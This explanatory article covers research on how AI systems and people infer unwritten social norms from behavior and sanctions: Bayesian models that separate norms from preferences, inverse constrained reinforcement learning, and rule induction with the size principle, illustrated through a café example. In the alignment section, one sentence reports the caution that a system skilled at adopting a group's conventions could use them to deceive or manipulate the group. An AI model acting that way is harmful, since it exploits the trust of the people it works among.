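# How machines infer unwritten social norms from behavior and sanctions

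## What does it mean for a machine to infer an unwritten norm?

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what its members may and may not do. Most are unwritten. Newcomers to a workplace, village or internet forum infer them from what others do, avoid and react to. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have built programs that attempt the same inference.

A woman visits a café for the first time and comes in through the front door. Over the next half hour, she sees one customer after another walk past the open front door and leave by a smaller door at the back. There is no sign about which door to use. She begins to suspect that she should use the back door too, although she could not say why, or whether anyone would mind if she didn't. A machine would need some way of reaching the same suspicion from the same observations.

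### Habit, convention, norm

Different facts could explain what she saw. Perhaps the customers all parked behind the building, and the back door was the shorter way for each of them. In that case, nobody's choice depended on anybody else's, and the pattern was a mere regularity. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

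Or perhaps the regulars gather in the yard behind the café to share taxis home. Each of them wants to use whichever door the others use, because someone who goes out by the front rides home alone. That is a convention, a pattern that each person gains by following as long as the others follow it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates the idea with a table of payoffs for greetings. A person who greets strangers the way everyone else does gets 1, and a person who picks a different greeting gets 0, while the payoff of the others falls only from 1 to 1 − ε, with ε close to zero. The person who deviates bears almost all of the loss, so the group has no reason to punish her.

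A third possibility is that the tram stops right outside the front door, so most customers would like to leave that way, but they would have to push through the queue at the counter. Each customer would prefer to take this short cut but have the others not take it. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide. If the regulars expect one another to leave by the back, and glare at people who don't, the café has a social norm.

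Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to situations of this kind, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that they may be sanctioned if they don't. If the regulars stopped believing that others went round by the back, they would go back to pushing through the queue. The norm in effect changes the game by changing how players rank its outcomes. In Bicchieri's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best outcome of the four is to cheat on a cooperative partner. Once a norm of cooperation exists, that outcome drops to third and mutual cooperation becomes the best.

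This definition consists almost entirely of beliefs and preferences, which a newcomer cannot see and which behavior reveals poorly. Bicchieri retells a report that the Ik, a people of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help they would then have to repay. A norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night, but an observer would rarely have seen anyone reciprocate.

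### Norms as public classifications

Bicchieri starts from the people who follow a norm, whereas the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast start from the people who punish. In *What is Law?* (2012), they show that a community can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer if it has "a common logic for classifying behavior as wrongful or not". They have social punishments in mind, and in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) they name withdrawn cooperation and damage to reputation. They also argue there that ordinary people need both a motive to punish and a way to coordinate on what to punish. If one customer hisses at people who leave by the front door, but the other customers see nothing wrong with it, he has not upheld a norm.

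No court or manager announces which conduct is permitted in a café and which is forbidden. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how to infer this from what people do and what they punish. Conduct counts as permitted if people reliably choose it and nobody punishes it. It counts as forbidden if it would serve people's interests but they reliably avoid it or are reliably punished for it. The essay also separates retaliation from punishment by third parties. A customer who is shoved aside in the queue may shove back on her own account, while a bystander who lost nothing but shakes his head is reacting to a breach of the shared rules. The bystander's reaction is more informative for someone trying to learn those rules.

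The classification account has a practical advantage for a learner because it covers rules that serve no purpose. Suppose the regulars glare even though there is no queue and no tram. Bicchieri's 2006 conditions fit this case awkwardly because they assume a mixed-motive game, although her later chapter allows for norms that did not arise from one. Groups do enforce such rules, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives dress codes and greeting rituals as examples. Researchers like to test machines on arbitrary norms because a system cannot guess them from what it already knows.

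For machine inference, a social norm is a shared classification of behavior as permitted or not permitted in a community, backed by its members' reactions. A sanction is any such reaction that signals approval or disapproval. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count everything from imprisonment to smiles, frowns and gossip as sanctions. This definition of a norm leaves out the unenforced social norms that Bicchieri recognizes. She holds that some people comply with a norm out of obligation or guilt. An observer would have great trouble telling an unenforced norm from a habit.

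### The learning problem

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, write a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 if that history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. The members of the community know ν, at least well enough to act on it, but the newcomer does not. She sees situations, actions and occasional sanctions, and from these she has to infer ν, or something close to it, and apply it to cases she has not seen. For example, she has to work out whether the rule binds a courier who never sat down, or whether it holds when the back door is locked, and she cannot do this just by remembering which customers went where.

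The function takes a whole history because some norms concern more than a single act. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish two forms:

- A prohibition forbids an action whenever it would have a certain effect. In their simulated orchard, an agent may not step onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. In the café, a customer may not go through a door if that puts him on the front pavement.
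- An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. When the river by the orchard is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 time steps. A café might oblige whoever empties the milk jug to refill it before sitting down.

One can turn either form into the other by negation, as the paper notes, and the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. In the paper's framework, believing in a norm means believing that agents comply with it at least a certain share of the time, so one man leaving by the front does not refute the rule.

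The newcomer gets evidence about ν in three ways. The most plentiful evidence is other people's compliance, but each instance of it is also the weakest evidence, since customers who leave by the back may have their own reasons. Compliance is especially hard to interpret for prohibitions. Bicchieri points out that when a prohibition is in force, we usually do not see the forbidden act, and that we cannot tell whether a rule or something else keeps people from doing it unless we know their beliefs and expectations.

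Other people's punished violations are rarer, because a norm that works leaves few violations to watch, but a single customer who goes out by the front to hisses from three tables may teach more than a dozen quiet exits by the back. Last, the newcomer can break the rule herself, by blunder or as an experiment. She pays for the lesson, but she gets to choose what to test, and Bicchieri thinks that some uncodified prohibitions, such as not staring at passers-by, can only be learned by trial and error. In both of these cases the sanction may fail to identify the offense. Wynn and colleagues stress that people mostly sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without an explanation. (She could also ask someone. But then, as the same authors observe, the task shrinks to following an instruction.)

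### Four ideas behind the methods

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift a belief. The probability of a hypothesis N after seeing data D is P(N | D) = P(D | N) × P(N) / P(D), so a hypothesis becomes more probable to the extent that it made the data more likely than its rivals did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer gives a back-door norm a prior probability of 10%. She thinks each customer would leave by the back 95% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After five back-door exits in a row, her belief rises to about 73%. But if she knows that everyone parked behind the building, and so would use the back door 95% of the time with or without a norm, the same five exits leave her belief at 10%.

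A Markov game is a model of several agents acting in a changing environment. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given what everyone does, and a reward for each agent, which represents that agent's own desires. An agent plans by comparing the values of its actions, where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, usually with later rewards counting for less. An agent that respects a norm can plan in the same way, with a penalty subtracted for violations. For example, a customer in a hurry would subtract the unpleasantness of being glared at from the value of the minute he saves by using the front door.

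Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. A model-free agent has no model of its environment. It keeps only a running estimate of how well each action has turned out, which it adjusts after every attempt. A model-free newcomer would leave by the front door, get glared at, and lower her estimate for that door. After enough visits she would settle on the back door, without ever representing a rule. A model-based learner builds or receives a model of the environment and plans with it. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the environment the others are learning about, which makes the process much less predictable.

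In inverse planning, an observer considers different combinations of desires, beliefs and norms a person might have, works out what a roughly rational planner with each combination would do, and uses Bayes' rule to favor the combinations that fit what the person did. Suppose a man checks the tram times, glances at the stop outside the front door and then walks the long way round by the back. A planner who only wanted to catch the tram would rarely do that, but one who also thought the front door was off limits would nearly always do it. The method depends on a reasonably accurate idea of what people want, so an observer who is wrong about whether the man wants to catch the tram can infer the wrong norm.

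### Where the methods come from, and why people want them

Research on normative multi-agent systems, the oldest of the traditions involved, deals with software agents that share an environment and need common rules. It supplied formal languages for norms, many taken from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) cites several of its papers on "norms detection" and "norms mining". Cognitive scientists contributed models of how people interpret one another's actions and how children learn rules so quickly. Multi-agent reinforcement learning contributed simulated worlds in which agents harvest, pollute and punish. One source of these worlds is Melting Pot, a suite from the AI company DeepMind that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan adapted for their orchard.

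These traditions disagree about what a learned norm is. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan treat it as a structured rule that a learner infers more or less rationally, in contrast to model-free learning, which they see as adjusting habits. Leibo and colleagues reject the rewards and preferences that both approaches rely on. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model does, to answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as ..." They also argue that many norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, are hard to put into words. If they are right, a learner whose candidate norms are all sentences in a logical language will never consider some of the norms around it. Language models may be better able to learn such norms, and Wynn and colleagues and *NormGym* (2026) have begun to test them as newcomers facing hidden norms.

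The practical interest comes largely from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want and society can accept. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that training a system on a fixed set of values or rules will almost surely fail because norms keep shifting in daily life. They call instead for normative competence, defined as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviors and adjust. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that AI agents that take over human roles without this ability may strain and eventually break the norms people maintain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan consider norms a promising target because an agent can comply with them while still chiefly serving its own user. Wynn and colleagues caution, however, that a system good at adopting a group's conventions could also use them to deceive or manipulate the group. Some norms are also terrible.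 Bicchieri, for example, analyzes honor killing as a social norm with expectations and sanctions. A machine could correctly infer that norm and know what the community punishes without learning whether the community is right.

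## How can a norm be told apart from a personal preference?

A customer who leaves a café by the back door may be following a rule, or he may just like the back door. An observer can't tell which from one exit. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people tell the difference by comparing individuals, since desires vary from person to person while a norm applies to everyone in the same setting. If several people with presumably different tastes all put up with the same small inconvenience, a norm is a better explanation than all of them happening to have unusual tastes.

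### A model with two possible causes

Tan and Ong model the smallest case they can, with one actor who may or may not comply with a norm and one judge who sees what the actor does and may object. The model has five yes-or-no variables:

- N: whether the norm exists.
- D₁: whether the actor wants to do the act in question.
- A₁: whether the actor does it.
- D₂: whether the judge wants the outcome that the act brings about.
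- A₂: whether the judge objects after a violation.

Each person has their own D, but the model represents norms as shared by having a single N influence both of them.

An observer starts with the probability of an action given a desire and a norm, P(A₁ | D₁, N). She cannot see the desire, so she averages over D₁ = yes and D₁ = no, weighting each by its probability: P(A₁ | N) = Σ P(A₁ | D₁, N) × P(D₁ | N). By Bayes' rule, her new belief in the norm is proportional to P(N) × P(A₁ | N). If the actor breaks the supposed norm and the judge responds, the observer also multiplies by the probability of that response, P(A₂ | N). She can run the same calculation for D₁ to infer what the actor probably wants, so a single action changes her beliefs about both the norm and the actor.

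### The café in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newcomer assigns a prior probability of 5% to a norm of leaving by the back door. She watches only customers who parked at the front, for whom the back door is a detour. If the norm exists, each of them follows it 95% of the time, regardless of personal preference. If it doesn't, 10% of people prefer the back door and use it 95% of the time, while everyone else uses it 10% of the time. Without a norm, a customer therefore leaves by the back with probability 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.185. Each back-door exit multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.95 / 0.185, or about 5.1.

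| Different customers seen leaving by the back | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first customer prefers the back door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 43% |
| 3 | 88% | 15% |
| 5 | over 99% | 10% |

After the newcomer sees one man leave by the back door, her best guess is still that there is no norm, but she has good reason to suspect that he likes that door. As more people leave that way, a norm becomes the better explanation, and her belief that he likes the back door returns to its initial strength.

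The result depends on the customers being different people. If she had watched one man leave by the back on five separate days, the probability of a norm would be only about 34%. Further visits would barely change it, because a personal preference for the back door would explain all of his exits.

If a fourth customer leaves by the front after three have left by the back, her belief falls from 88% to about 30%.

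She learns whether there is a norm mainly from customers who would find it inconvenient to follow. Customers who parked at the back use the back door 95% of the time anyway, so she learns almost nothing from watching them. Even if a norm raised that figure to 99%, seeing twenty of them in a row use the back door would make her only about 11% confident that the norm exists.

### Do people reason this way?

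Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them two illustrated stories. The first concerns a possible obligation. Bailey finishes a meal at a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The second concerns a possible prohibition. Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can object or keep quiet. The researchers chose norms that are common but not universal so that participants' certainty could rise or fall.

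For each story, Tan and Ong randomly assigned every participant to one of five groups. One group rated how likely the norm and the desires were at the outset, and how likely the desires would be if the norm did or did not exist. Three other groups rated how likely each action was given the desires alone, the norm alone, or both. The model's probabilities came from these four groups' ratings. The last group (49 people for the trays, 51 for the littering) rated the norm and the desires after learning what the characters had done. Tan and Ong compared those answers with the model's, which they had not tuned to match.

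They also compared several versions of the model. In the full version, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. A second version keeps desire and duty separate, which Tan and Ong liken to Kant's view. In a third, closer to Hume, a norm affects behavior only by changing what people want. Two simpler versions each leave out one part, either the norm or the desires. The table gives each version's correlation with the participants' judgments, where 1 is a perfect fit.

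| Version of the model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects desires only | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires without a norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The participants behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Their belief in the norm fell when the actor broke it and recovered when the onlooker objected. But the correlations are weak evidence for the full version over the other models. In the tray story, a model with no norm does as well as the full version, and two simpler versions do better. Averaged over both stories, the full version has a correlation of 0.939, compared with 0.931 for the next best model.

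The participants' direct ratings support it more strongly. They thought people would be more likely to want the tray returned if the norm existed, which counts against keeping desires and norms separate. They also thought someone with a given desire would be more likely to return the tray if there was a norm, which counts against the Humean version. The versions differ more clearly in the littering story, perhaps because prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want. The Humean version treats the dropped paper mainly as a sign that Avery wanted to drop it, so its estimate of the norm's probability stays too high.

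Each story had one actor and one judge, so the experiment shows that people combine evidence from two roles, but not that they add up evidence over a series of strangers, as the newcomer does in the café. Many participants were also nearly certain of the norm before anyone had acted, and Tan and Ong suggest repeating the test in a less familiar setting. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan later applied the shared-constraint idea to whole sets of norms at once, using simulated learners that assume everyone else already knows the rules.

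### From rewards to hidden constraints

Engineers who want robots to learn from human demonstrations face much the same problem. Their standard tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behavior the best available. That single function combines all of a person's motives. In the café, the method might infer that customers enjoy using the back door, or that they dislike the front one. The data alone rarely determine a single reward function. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since it makes every action equally good.

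Whether customers use the back door because they like it or because the front door is banned matters once circumstances change. Suppose the owner opens a side door closer to the car park than the back door. Customers who like the back door will keep using it, but those who are only avoiding the front door will switch to the side door.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning separates norms from preferences by taking the reward as given and learning the constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward in a world without constraints. An observer using the newer method might assume that customers want to reach their cars quickly, then ask which hidden prohibitions would explain why they don't take the quickest way.

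Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its basic mathematical form. They assume that a person picks a path ξ with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward R(ξ), so good paths are common and poor ones rare. For a set of constraints C, the probability of a path is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) × 1_C(ξ) / Z(C).

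Here 1_C(ξ) is 1 if the path respects the constraints and 0 if it breaks any, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed paths. The probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of its paths, and the method looks for the C that maximizes this product. The rewards of the observed paths are fixed, so the only way to raise the product is to shrink Z(C). The best C therefore forbids high-reward paths that nobody took while allowing every observed path.

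Suppose a customer parked at the front loses 1 unit of reward by walking to his car from the front door and 3 units by walking from the back door. With no ban, he would leave by the back about 12% of the time. If the front door is banned, he always leaves by the back, so each such exit becomes 8.4 times as probable. For a customer parked at the back, the two losses are swapped, and the ban raises the probability of leaving by the back only from 88% to 100%, a factor of 1.14. Scobee and Sastry ran into this effect in a simulated grid where agents had to cross from left to right. The rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left, but their algorithm never found that ban because hardly any agent would have made such a move anyway.

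Taken literally, the objective has the absurd solution of forbidding everything that nobody was seen doing. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, always the one that rules out the most probable unseen behavior, and stopping when another would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a penalty on the size of the constraint set in the objective. Either way, someone has to decide how much better the fit must be to justify another prohibition.

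Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and gave the algorithm no information about the obstacle. They did give it a baseline reward that represented what the walkers wanted. They had learned this reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly inferred a blocked area in the middle, but it missed some blocked squares and marked three free ones as forbidden. A newcomer could get a similar baseline by watching how people leave other cafés.

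The method requires that no demonstration contain a violation, which is awkward for social norms because people often break them. If one man left by the front, the method would rule out the back-door rule entirely, whereas the Bayesian newcomer would only become less sure of it. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work, a change that a norm learner can hardly do without.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to settings with too many situations to list. A neural network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely an action is to be allowed in a given situation. Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints. Then the network lowers its scores for things the agent does but the demonstrators don't, while a penalty discourages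 it from forbidding too much.

Their most relevant experiment tested whether a constraint learned from one robot transfers to others. They learned the constraint from the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, which was not allowed to go too far backwards, and imposed it on two other robots. One had a different body and a different goal, and the other was the original with two of its legs disabled. Both matched expert performance under the learned constraint. Two simpler learning methods produced constraints that the robots never broke, but these forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than one that had ignored the constraints. A learned norm should pass this kind of test because, unlike one person's preference, it ought to hold for people with different bodies and goals.

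### Pooling people and tasks

A single demonstrator with a single goal leaves most of the world unvisited. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already proposed looking for one constraint shared across many tasks, such as a car accident that every driver must avoid wherever he is going. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this into a game. For each task, a simulated player tries to earn at least as much reward as the expert who demonstrated it, which in their experiments was another trained program. An opponent chooses one constraint c that all the players have to obey, and it does best by penalizing what the players do and the experts avoid. In simplified form, the opponent maximizes

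Σᵢ [J(πᵢ, c) − J(πᵢᴱ, c)],

where J(π, c) is how much a way of behaving π violates c, πᵢ is the player's behavior on task i, and πᵢᴱ is the expert's.

An experiment tested this in a maze whose walls a simulated robot could walk through for a penalty, making them more like prohibitions than physical barriers. When the learner saw experts perform only one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate sets of walls and combining them also failed. Training on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the real maze.

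Kim and colleagues also worked out when demonstrations would identify a constraint exactly. The observer needs as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of situation and action, so a world with 100 situations and 4 actions would require 400. Each expert must also be giving up some reward because of the constraint, which rules out the customers parked at the back. Kim and colleagues consider these requirements too demanding, so they aim for a constraint that keeps the learner safe on the kinds of task it is likely to meet, even if it is wrong about situations that never come up.

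All these methods need to know what each person wants, which a newcomer mostly doesn't. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement. They start from the premise that if two ways of behaving both stay within the limits, so does any mixture of them. The learner treats all mixtures of the observed behavior as permitted and everything else as forbidden. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe in every case that fits the data. Kim and colleagues reply that a learner restricted to mixtures of what others have done may do badly at anything new. A newcomer who copied only the exits she had seen would keep to the café's rule but never try the side door.

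Lindner and colleagues compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning at a simulated road junction. Both methods were trained only on demonstrations of cars turning left or right, and then had to drive straight on. Given about 200 demonstrations, the new method drove safely and well. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but it broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. It missed the rules that conflicted with the driver's goals, as many social norms do.

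They also prove that a shared constraint cannot always be written as a single penalty added to everyone's reward. For example, if a café tolerates occasional exits by the front door, a penalty that keeps a relaxed customer to the permitted number would be too small for a customer who is always late. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the constraint a different weight for each task.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to train neural networks that keep a machine within safe states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) considers the shortcut of directly learning the probability that an action is safe, where "safe" means that experts tend to do it. This definition would be too strict for norms, because plenty of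 unusual behavior is acceptable.

Of the new methods, the one Shah, Lisowska and colleagues present in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is closest to Tan and Ong's idea, because it infers shared constraints and individual tastes together. They simulated two kinds of walker on a small grid, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, neither of which can enter water. The learner received ten paths from each kind, shuffled and unlabeled. It alternated between estimating which taste produced each path and updating its estimates of the tastes and the forbidden tiles. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden tiles was 0.027, compared with 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues and 0.25 for a descendant of Scobee and Sastry's.

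However, separating tastes seems to contribute little to the learner's success. When Shah and colleagues made the learner assume that all the walkers had the same taste, its score for finding forbidden tiles (on a scale where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.907 to 0.891, a drop much smaller than the variation between runs. The learner also marked ordinary tiles as forbidden where neither kind of walker had any reason to go, and someone has to tell it in advance how many tastes there are.

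### When everyone shares the taste, or the obstacle

Inferring a norm from many people acting alike requires assuming that their other reasons for acting are independent. On a hot afternoon, every customer may prefer the shady yard behind the café, so the fifth customer who leaves by the back adds little evidence beyond the first. The newcomer's calculation would still give over 99%, because it is based on five independent choices rather than five responses to the same heat.

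A shared obstacle can produce the same behavior as a norm. Suppose an observer gives a 5% prior probability to a norm of leaving by the back door and another 5% to the front door sticking, and either would make people leave by the back 95% of the time. Seeing five customers do so makes coincidence very unlikely, but it leaves the norm and the sticking door at about 50% each, and watching another fifty customers would not change that.

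Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does not try to distinguish rules from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because of its engine, and they count both equally as constraints. The water in Shah and colleagues' experiment and the obstacle that the sixteen volunteers walked around were also physical barriers. A robot that only has to avoid trouble may not need to know the difference, but a newcomer who wants to learn what her neighbors consider wrong does need to know it.

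More varied evidence helps with both problems. If the same customers happily leave other cafés by the front on hot afternoons, a shared taste for shade becomes a less likely explanation. If one of them pushes the front door and it opens easily, it wasn't stuck. Onlookers' reactions also help, because a physical barrier stops people without anyone having to show disapproval. The judge matters in Tan and Ong's stories because Casey's request to return the tray is hard to explain by what Bailey wants or by a problem with the tray-return station.

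## How does a learner settle on one rule when many rules fit?

A newcomer who has worked out that the café has a norm may still not know what the norm is. On her next visit, she sees four customers separately go through a door behind the counter into the kitchen, and the staff tell each of them off. The café has two other staff rooms, an office and a storeroom. Several rules could fit everything she has seen. Customers may have to keep out of the kitchen, or out of all three rooms. If all four were wearing coats, the rule might even be that customers in coats must keep out of the kitchen, because coats bring in dirt.

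Bayesian rule induction uses Bayes' theorem to choose among candidate rules. It needs a grammar that generates the candidates, a prior probability for each one, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the real rule. It also needs a search method, because there are usually too many candidates to check one by one.

### Building rules from a grammar

A grammar in this sense is a recipe for assembling rules from parts, with a probability attached to each choice. One for the café, with invented numbers, might go like this:

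1. With probability 0.5, there is no rule. Otherwise, begin with "customers must keep out of".
2. Add a place: "any staff room" (probability 0.4), or the kitchen, the office or the storeroom (0.2 each).
3. With probability 0.8, stop. Otherwise, add "while wearing a coat" or "before noon" (0.5 each) and repeat this step.

A rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produce it. "Keep out of the kitchen" gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, "keep out of any staff room" gets 0.16, and "keep out of the kitchen while wearing a coat" gets 0.008. The third step can repeat any number of times, so the grammar generates infinitely many rules, but each added condition makes a rule ten times less probable. The preference for short rules comes from how the grammar builds them, so the learner needs no separate penalty for length.

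### The size principle

Suppose that people who break a rule are equally likely to do so in any of the ways it forbids. If only the kitchen is off limits, every offense has to happen in the kitchen. If all three rooms are off limits, each offense has a one-in-three chance of happening there, and the chance of four in a row is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 81. The evidence therefore favors the kitchen rule by 81 to 1. In general, for a rule N that people can break in size(N) equally likely ways, the probability of n violations that all fit the rule is

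P(D | N) = (1 / size(N))ⁿ.

Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. Of the rules that fit all the examples, the narrowest gains the most probability, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. In the café grammar, although the wider rule started out twice as probable as the kitchen rule, the kitchen rule is about 40 times as probable after four offenses.

The factor of 81 depends heavily on the assumption of even sampling. If the kitchen is next to the toilets, and 90% of the customers who stray into a staff room end up there, the wider rule also predicts mostly kitchen offenses, and the factor falls to about 1.5. The newcomer therefore has to know where people tend to stray, much as she had to know where they had parked in the earlier example.

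The size principle alone would also favor the narrowest rule that fits, which forbids only the four entries she saw and wouldn't help her judge a fifth. The prior counteracts this preference for narrow rules. Suppose half the café's customers wear coats, and all four offenders did. The coat rule then predicts the evidence 2⁴ = 16 times as well as the plain kitchen rule, but its prior is a tenth as high, so it ends up only 1.6 times as probable. If the staff then told off a customer without a coat for entering the kitchen, that would rule out the coat rule.

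### How people read a handful of violations

Psychologists had already used the size principle to explain how children learn the meanings of words. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that it could also explain why people interpret moral rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, even when the evidence is sparse and ambiguous. Suppose the café's staff scold customers who leave dirty cups on the table. The rule could be that each customer must clear away her own cup, or that everyone must make sure no dirty cups are left. The first rule is narrower, because a customer's own cups are only some of the cups. If the staff scold people only about their own cups, the narrower rule is the better explanation.

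In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May describes how Nichols's later book extends this argument. Children mostly hear about what they should not do, so they reasonably conclude that a rule against breaking promises covers their own promises and does not oblige them to stop other people from breaking theirs. The same reasoning applies to whether a rule forbids only intended harm or also harm foreseen as a side effect, since intended harms are a subset of foreseen ones.

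Ayars and Nichols (2017) raise a complication in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. In the 2016 research, participants saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, and inferred a rule about acts, one that prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle applies only once to a single example, so the participants had probably expected a rule about acts from the start.

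This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the other rules they know, most of which are about acts. They call it an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules in general are like, and they tested whether experience can change it:

- In the first study, participants learned either three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome or three that prohibited producing one. Those in the first group were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome.
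- In the second, participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to expect another of that kind than participants who had learned only one.
- In the third, participants read examples of laws that applied either to deliberate acts or to accidents as well. Those who read the laws covering accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

In terms of the café grammar, people seem to adjust the probabilities in the recipe as they learn more rules. The studies show that experience can shift the bias, but not that experience created it. May adds that rules about omissions are very common. People wrong one another by leaving debts unpaid, emails unanswered and dishes unwashed, so an account of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. He also suspects that people learn many of the exceptions, such as the one for white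 lies, by finding out over time that these acts go unpunished and cause little hurt.

The most detailed numbers come from research on whom a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, showed 480 adults a picture of an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the islanders belonged to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group and labeled each as breaking a rule. Participants decided whether the rule also applied to other islanders and to a spiky purple visitor called a Zorg. The researchers varied what share of the population belonged to the offenders' group.

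If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, four offenders drawn at random would all come from a 20% minority only once in 625 times, but they would all come from an 80% majority about 41% of the time. So participants who follow the size principle should mostly limit the rule to the group when it is small. Other psychologists had suggested that people automatically tie rules to groups. In their experiments, for example, children who heard that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' kind. Such an automatic bias would not depend on group size, because ribbons were equally common in the small and large groups.

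The table shows how often participants applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer outside the offenders' group. The second column gives the prediction for a Bayesian learner who starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule binds everyone or only one group. The last column, calculated from these results, shows how strongly a learner would have to favor a rule for everyone at the outset to match what the participants did.

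| Offenders' group as share of island | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adult participants | Initial odds needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | about 2 to 1 |

Group size affected the answers in the predicted direction, which counts against a purely automatic group bias. But participants were much more likely than the unbiased learner to apply the rule to everyone. Partington and colleagues explain this as a prior in favor of inclusive rules. That explanation seems incomplete, because the last column shows that no single prior fits all four rows. Participants may have had very different priors or given group size less weight than the formula does. They may also have doubted that the four offenders were a random sample, since an experimenter had picked them.

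*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports the same adult results alongside a study of 120 children. When the offenders came from the 20% minority, five- and six-year-olds still applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time. Seven- and eight-year-olds did so 38% of the time, close to the adults' 28%. When the offenders came from the 80% majority, the children as a whole did so 55% of the time. The younger children's judgments therefore varied little with group size, although the rules they stated in their own words did vary somewhat.

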